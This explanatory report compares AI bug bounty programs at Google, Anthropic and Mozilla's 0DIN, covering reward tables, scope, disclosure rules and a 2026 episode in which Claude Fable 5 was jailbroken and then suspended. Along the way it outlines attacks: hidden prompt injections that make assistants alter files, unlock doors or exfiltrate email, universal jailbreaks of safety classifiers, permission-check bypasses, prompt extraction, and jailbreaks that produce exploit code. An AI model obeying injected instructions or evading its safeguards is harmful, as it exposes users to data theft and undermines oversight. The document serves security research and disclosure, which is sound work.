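Google began its separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, after two years of handling many AI reports under its abuse rules. The program accepts a report if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. One panel now reviews both security and abuse reports and pays the highest amount that either set of rules allows.

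The reward depends on the product and on what the attacker can do. Google's flagship products are Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the remaining Workspace applications and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a lower tier. The table gives the highest base rewards at the program's launch.

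| Category | What the attacker can do | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Change a victim's account or data | $20,000 flagship, $15,000 standard, $10,000 other |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Extract private information without the victim's approval | $15,000 flagship and standard, $10,000 other |
| Phishing enablement | Put convincing fake content on a Google-branded site | $5,000 |
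| Model theft | Copy a model's complete, confidential parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently alter the information a victim's AI system relies on | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Extract data that is not security-sensitive | Less than $5,000 |
| Unauthorized use | Turn on server features without permission | Less than $5,000 |
| Denial of service | Persistently block other users from a service | Less than $5,000 |

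SecurityWeek reported the amounts for rogue actions and sensitive data. McDade's (2025) *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* reported the $5,000 limits. The smallest cash reward was $100, for denial of service in a standard product, as Miliani (2025) noted in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

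Google pays four times as much for a rogue action in a flagship product as for the theft of a complete model, even though the theft might cost the company far more. But the lower reward does not cover every way of stealing a model. Under the February 2025 rules, someone who could run their own code on Google's most sensitive servers could earn $101,010 before any multiplier.

If a researcher hides an instruction in an email and Gemini follows it and alters the victim's files in Drive, the base reward is up to $20,000, because this is a rogue action in a flagship product. The AI program uses the multipliers from Google's general bounty, which in February 2025 paid 1.5 times the base for an exceptional report. Such a report had to explain the root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation, such as requiring the user's approval before Gemini changes a file. That brings the reward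 to as much as $30,000, which Google says is the most a single report can earn, even though it also offers a bonus for novelty. Under the same rules, a poor report earned half the base, or up to $10,000.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws by the time the program opened. Much of that may have come from one invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the total includes all of that money, researchers had earned very little from two years of ordinary AI reports.

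Payments then picked up. The new program had paid $350,000 by the time Google published its results for 2025, and the total for AI flaws had reached $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Chrome researchers earned $3.7 million that year, but the AI program existed for only the last three months of 2025. Google's top reward for Android, its phone operating system, is also 50 times its top reward for an AI flaw. Google raised the Android reward to $1.5 million in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

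### Why an unlocked door qualifies and a jailbreak does not

Google still judges an attack by its result, as it did in 2023. In a direct prompt injection, users type the overriding instructions into their own session, so there is no separate victim. News reports that seemed to disagree about whether Google's program covers prompt injection therefore both make sense. SecurityWeek listed it as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* included it among the flaws that Google pays for.

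One of Google's examples of a qualifying attack is a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Another is an instruction that makes an assistant summarize all of a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker. In both attacks, someone other than the victim wrote the instruction. Google can limit the damage with ordinary software, for instance by requiring a PIN before the door opens.

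Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the program in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* and gave two practical reasons for sending jailbreak reports to each product's feedback function rather than to the bounty program. The function records details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the model version and the user's context. Fixing a jailbreak also takes long-term safety training across the whole model, whereas Google wants its bounty to reward researchers promptly.

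OpenAI's biology bounty weakens both reasons. Its participants know which model and product they are testing and start from a clean chat, so there is little hidden context to record. In other cases, a bounty form could ask for the same details. A slow repair also doesn't have to delay payment, because OpenAI's terms offer the reward for answering the five questions, however long the company takes to improve its safeguards.

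Google has a stronger case against paying for every jailbreak. People can make a chatbot break its content rules in countless ways, many of them harmless, and reviewers would have to decide which mattered. OpenAI avoids that work by selecting its testers and setting the questions, and it excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties much as Google does. OpenAI's example therefore supports a narrow contest for the most dangerous jailbreaks, which Google's AI program lacks. The forum post argues that every major developer should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who finds such a jailbreak in Gemini can report it to Google but cannot earn a reward from the AI program.

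### Publication and legal protection

Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects them to give it time to fix the flaw first. In its general rules, it promises to respond promptly and fix flaws within a "sensible timeframe", and asks for "reasonable advance notice" in return, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Researchers who publish before a fix will usually lose the reward, although Google considers each case separately. Reports submitted through a vulnerability broker also typically earn nothing, so a researcher who tries to sell the same Gemini flaw to both 0DIN and Google risks losing Google's payment.

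OpenAI has kept more control over disclosure. Its original bounty rules prohibited publication, and the biology bounty's April terms require secrecy and give no end date. It has been more flexible in practice with conventional flaws. rootxharsh and colleagues published their account on September 13, 12 days after OpenAI marked their report resolved. They removed a link to the internal code at OpenAI's request and included the company's comment on the award, but they described the attack in detail.

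Google's general rules require that testing not break any law, and they contain no safe harbor for researchers. Google may cancel the program at any time and has complete discretion over payment. It also advises researchers to create a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee that it will restore an account its systems disable.

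## Anthropic and Mozilla's 0DIN: paying for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are central to what Anthropic and Mozilla's 0DIN buy, whereas Google sends jailbreak reports to a feedback function and OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns. Anthropic wants to find holes in its own safeguards, while 0DIN buys attacks on other companies' models and builds security products from them.

### Anthropic's safety bounty

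Anthropic began with an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in models it had already released. In August 2024 it added a bounty for flaws in unreleased safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The new bounty paid up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Getting a model to reveal credit card details once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many bounty programs specifically excluded jailbreaks.

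Participants were testing Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for forbidden subjects. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content, uses Claude to generate example conversations from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

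The first test, in 2024, used a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the same test, so the result did not show that a practical safeguard could resist jailbreaks.

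Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The share that worked fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38% but still required 23.7% more computation.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make this version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

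Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks, from a two-person team, to be clearly universal. It considered another borderline, partly because the entrant had to change it substantially for some questions. It still paid the four entrants a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update its defenses. But a real attacker has more than a week and may not need a method that works on every question.

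In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on May 18 and helped the company prepare for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it expected some future models to need (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only program on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if those jailbreaks could extract information about biological threats.

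The bounty is one of several ways Anthropic looks for jailbreaks. The company also hires outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for them.

Later classifiers have resisted jailbreaks better while refusing fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that uses little computation to check the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests and required about 1% more computation, so the objection to the 2024 prototype no longer applies.

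### Anthropic's security bounty

In May 2026, Anthropic opened a separate security bounty to the public on HackerOne. It covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to a different team. The bounty replaced an earlier disclosure program, which Anthropic closed to new reports.

Anthropic's written policy lists only two amounts, both a discretionary $100. One is for a report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, and the other is for a flaw that Anthropic gets a third party to fix. When several people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns a reward. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports from AI or automated scanners.

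Some of the exclusions concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass this check, but warns that it is already working on a broader fix and will probably close many of the reports as duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic holds the user responsible when other software runs an altered file. The policy does not mention prompt injection. A researcher who hijacks Claude through a web page would probably have to show that the attack broke a control in the code. Otherwise, Anthropic could treat the attack as a problem with the model's responses.

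Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but they must first wait for its written confirmation, which has no deadline. They can still report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic also offers a safe harbor, which Google's general rules lack.

### The Fable 5 episode

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic used bounties to test the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, which worked on simpler tasks with both offensive and defensive uses, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

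The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got further. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days it could make the model take several malicious steps in a row. It did not complete a long attack, and it warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by its testing time. Even so, the bounty results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

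Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls barred access by foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

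There is no sign that a bounty was involved. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a phone call with the White House. Kahn added that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who criticized OpenAI's publication ban in 2023, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and thought the finding was weak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made the model do ordinary defensive work. It had repaired code containing known or deliberately planted flaws, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into tests of the repairs. She wrote that any attempt to block this behavior would make the model less useful to defenders. About 100 security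 professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic's own tests support much of her case. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. The finding was not purely defensive, because code that exploits a flaw goes beyond repairing it. But an attacker who could get the same code from a weaker model would have gained little from Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the open letter's signatories also argued that other models could do similar work.

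The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Within weeks, Anthropic had developed a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests, as Moussouris had predicted. She replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos.

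In September, Anthropic lifted some of its restrictions with its next version, Fable 5.1. All users can now search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones.

"Critical" is the top level of the draft severity scale that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the episode. Anthropic scores a cyberattack-related jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still require and how easily someone could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets the lowest rating.

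Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would probably rank at or near the bottom for a similar reason. A shared scale might have given officials a basis for a milder response. But they would have reason to want an independent grader, since a developer can lose its product if a jailbreak scores highly.

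Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It promised to review the reports and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, but it didn't mention a reward in its announcement. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also describes a submission channel without mentioning payment.

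### What 0DIN buys

0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, pays for flaws in widely used commercial and open-source models. Under its October 2026 policy, 0DIN accepts a model flaw only if it lies in the model itself, not in the surrounding software. To qualify, an application flaw must start with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorized action. An ordinary coding error in a chatbot's website therefore does not qualify, even if it exposes customers' conversations.

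The table shows the rewards for model flaws that 0DIN listed in June 2026.

| Flaw | What the researcher achieves | Listed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and layers disclosure | Extracts or deduces the model's learned parameters and design | $15,000 |
| Content manipulation | Puts harmful or misleading material into what the model reads or produces | $5,000 |
| Interpreter jailbreak | Escapes the restricted environment in which the model runs code | $2,500 |
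| Guardrail jailbreak | Makes the model produce restricted content | $500 to $1,000 |
| Prompt extraction | Reveals the developer's hidden instructions to the model | $100 |

For attacks on applications, 0DIN sets the reward by what the hijacked system does. An attack that reads private data earns up to $2,500, one that changes data up to $5,000, and one that runs commands up to $15,000.

The $100 reward conflicts with the October policy, which sets a minimum of $500. It was probably never available for most models, because the June list marked prompt extraction "N/A" for every model it named. Yet 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* puts prompt extraction in its $2,500 tier. Some developers do not regard system prompts as secret, and Anthropic publishes its own.

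The policy also allows guardrail jailbreaks to be rated high severity, which would pay up to $5,000, but the listed range suggests that most earn far less. In June, 0DIN would not buy jailbreaks on some common subjects: illicit substances for Claude and Grok, and copyright violations for Grok and several other models. It named no such exceptions for Google's Gemini models, so a researcher could sell 0DIN a Gemini jailbreak that Google's own bounty would not pay for.

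### How 0DIN handles a report

0DIN recommends that researchers first send a short summary naming the affected models. Within three business days, it says whether the flaw is in scope and what it is likely to pay, so a researcher can decide before handing over the details whether to sell. It then tries to validate the full report within two weeks. If the two sides agree on a contract, it submits payment within 30 days. Researchers can stay anonymous in public but must show 0DIN a government-issued photo ID to get paid.

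Two people often find the same jailbreak, and 0DIN also pays some of those who report it later. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter receives the full reward, the second 50% and the third 20%, and anyone later gets only credit. If three people report a $500 flaw, 0DIN pays them $500, $250 and $100, or $850 in total. The payments stop if someone has already told the vendor or the public about the flaw.

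For more serious flaws, reporters split one reward if their reports arrive within seven days of the first. Two equally good reports of a $2,500 flaw would earn $1,250 each. If one report is better, its author receives an additional payment. The low-severity rule costs 0DIN more per flaw, but it reduces the risk for researchers of spending time on a jailbreak that somebody else may already have submitted.

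Researchers must keep their findings confidential during the two-week validation period. If they sign a contract, they must stay silent until 0DIN publishes. 0DIN then tries to contact the vendor with an overview of the flaw, and the vendor can ask for the full report. If the flaw is in an application and the vendor doesn't answer three attempts over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days instead of allowing up to 120.

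0DIN publicly discloses flaws in the models themselves only once it considers them mitigated. This avoids giving attackers a working jailbreak, but a researcher who sells one may have to keep quiet about it for years if developers cannot stop it. A vendor that ignores 0DIN's messages also faces no deadline for public disclosure.

### What 0DIN does with its catalog

0DIN uses the reports it validates in three commercial products. Its Scanner runs automated tests, called probes, to check whether known attacks work on a customer's AI system. A second product supplies packs of probes to companies that have their own testing tools, and a third detects attacks as they happen. Mozilla's terms let 0DIN use every submission, including those it does not buy.

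This business gives 0DIN a reason to pay for flaws in models it doesn't own, much as Protect AI paid for flaws in open-source libraries. It also creates a conflict of interest, because 0DIN alone decides when to publish a jailbreak, and an unpublished one is worth more to its customers. 0DIN's disclosure policy does not specify whether customers can receive a probe before the model's developer has fixed the flaw.

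0DIN runs its catalog of known jailbreaks against each new model. During the Fable 5 episode, it reported that 11 of them had worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The same kind of test had found 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall credits Anthropic with real progress but calls 11 a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short.

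The fall from 91 to 11 may therefore overstate the improvement. Hall does not give the size of the catalog or the severity of the 11 jailbreaks, so the count does not measure how much harm they could have done. The count is also consistent with Anthropic's bounty participants failing to find a universal jailbreak, since 0DIN buys much narrower ones.

Hall blames the suspension on a different jailbreak, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published. Anthropic, Kahn and Moussouris all trace the suspension to the Amazon report. Their explanation is more credible because Anthropic and Moussouris had read that report.
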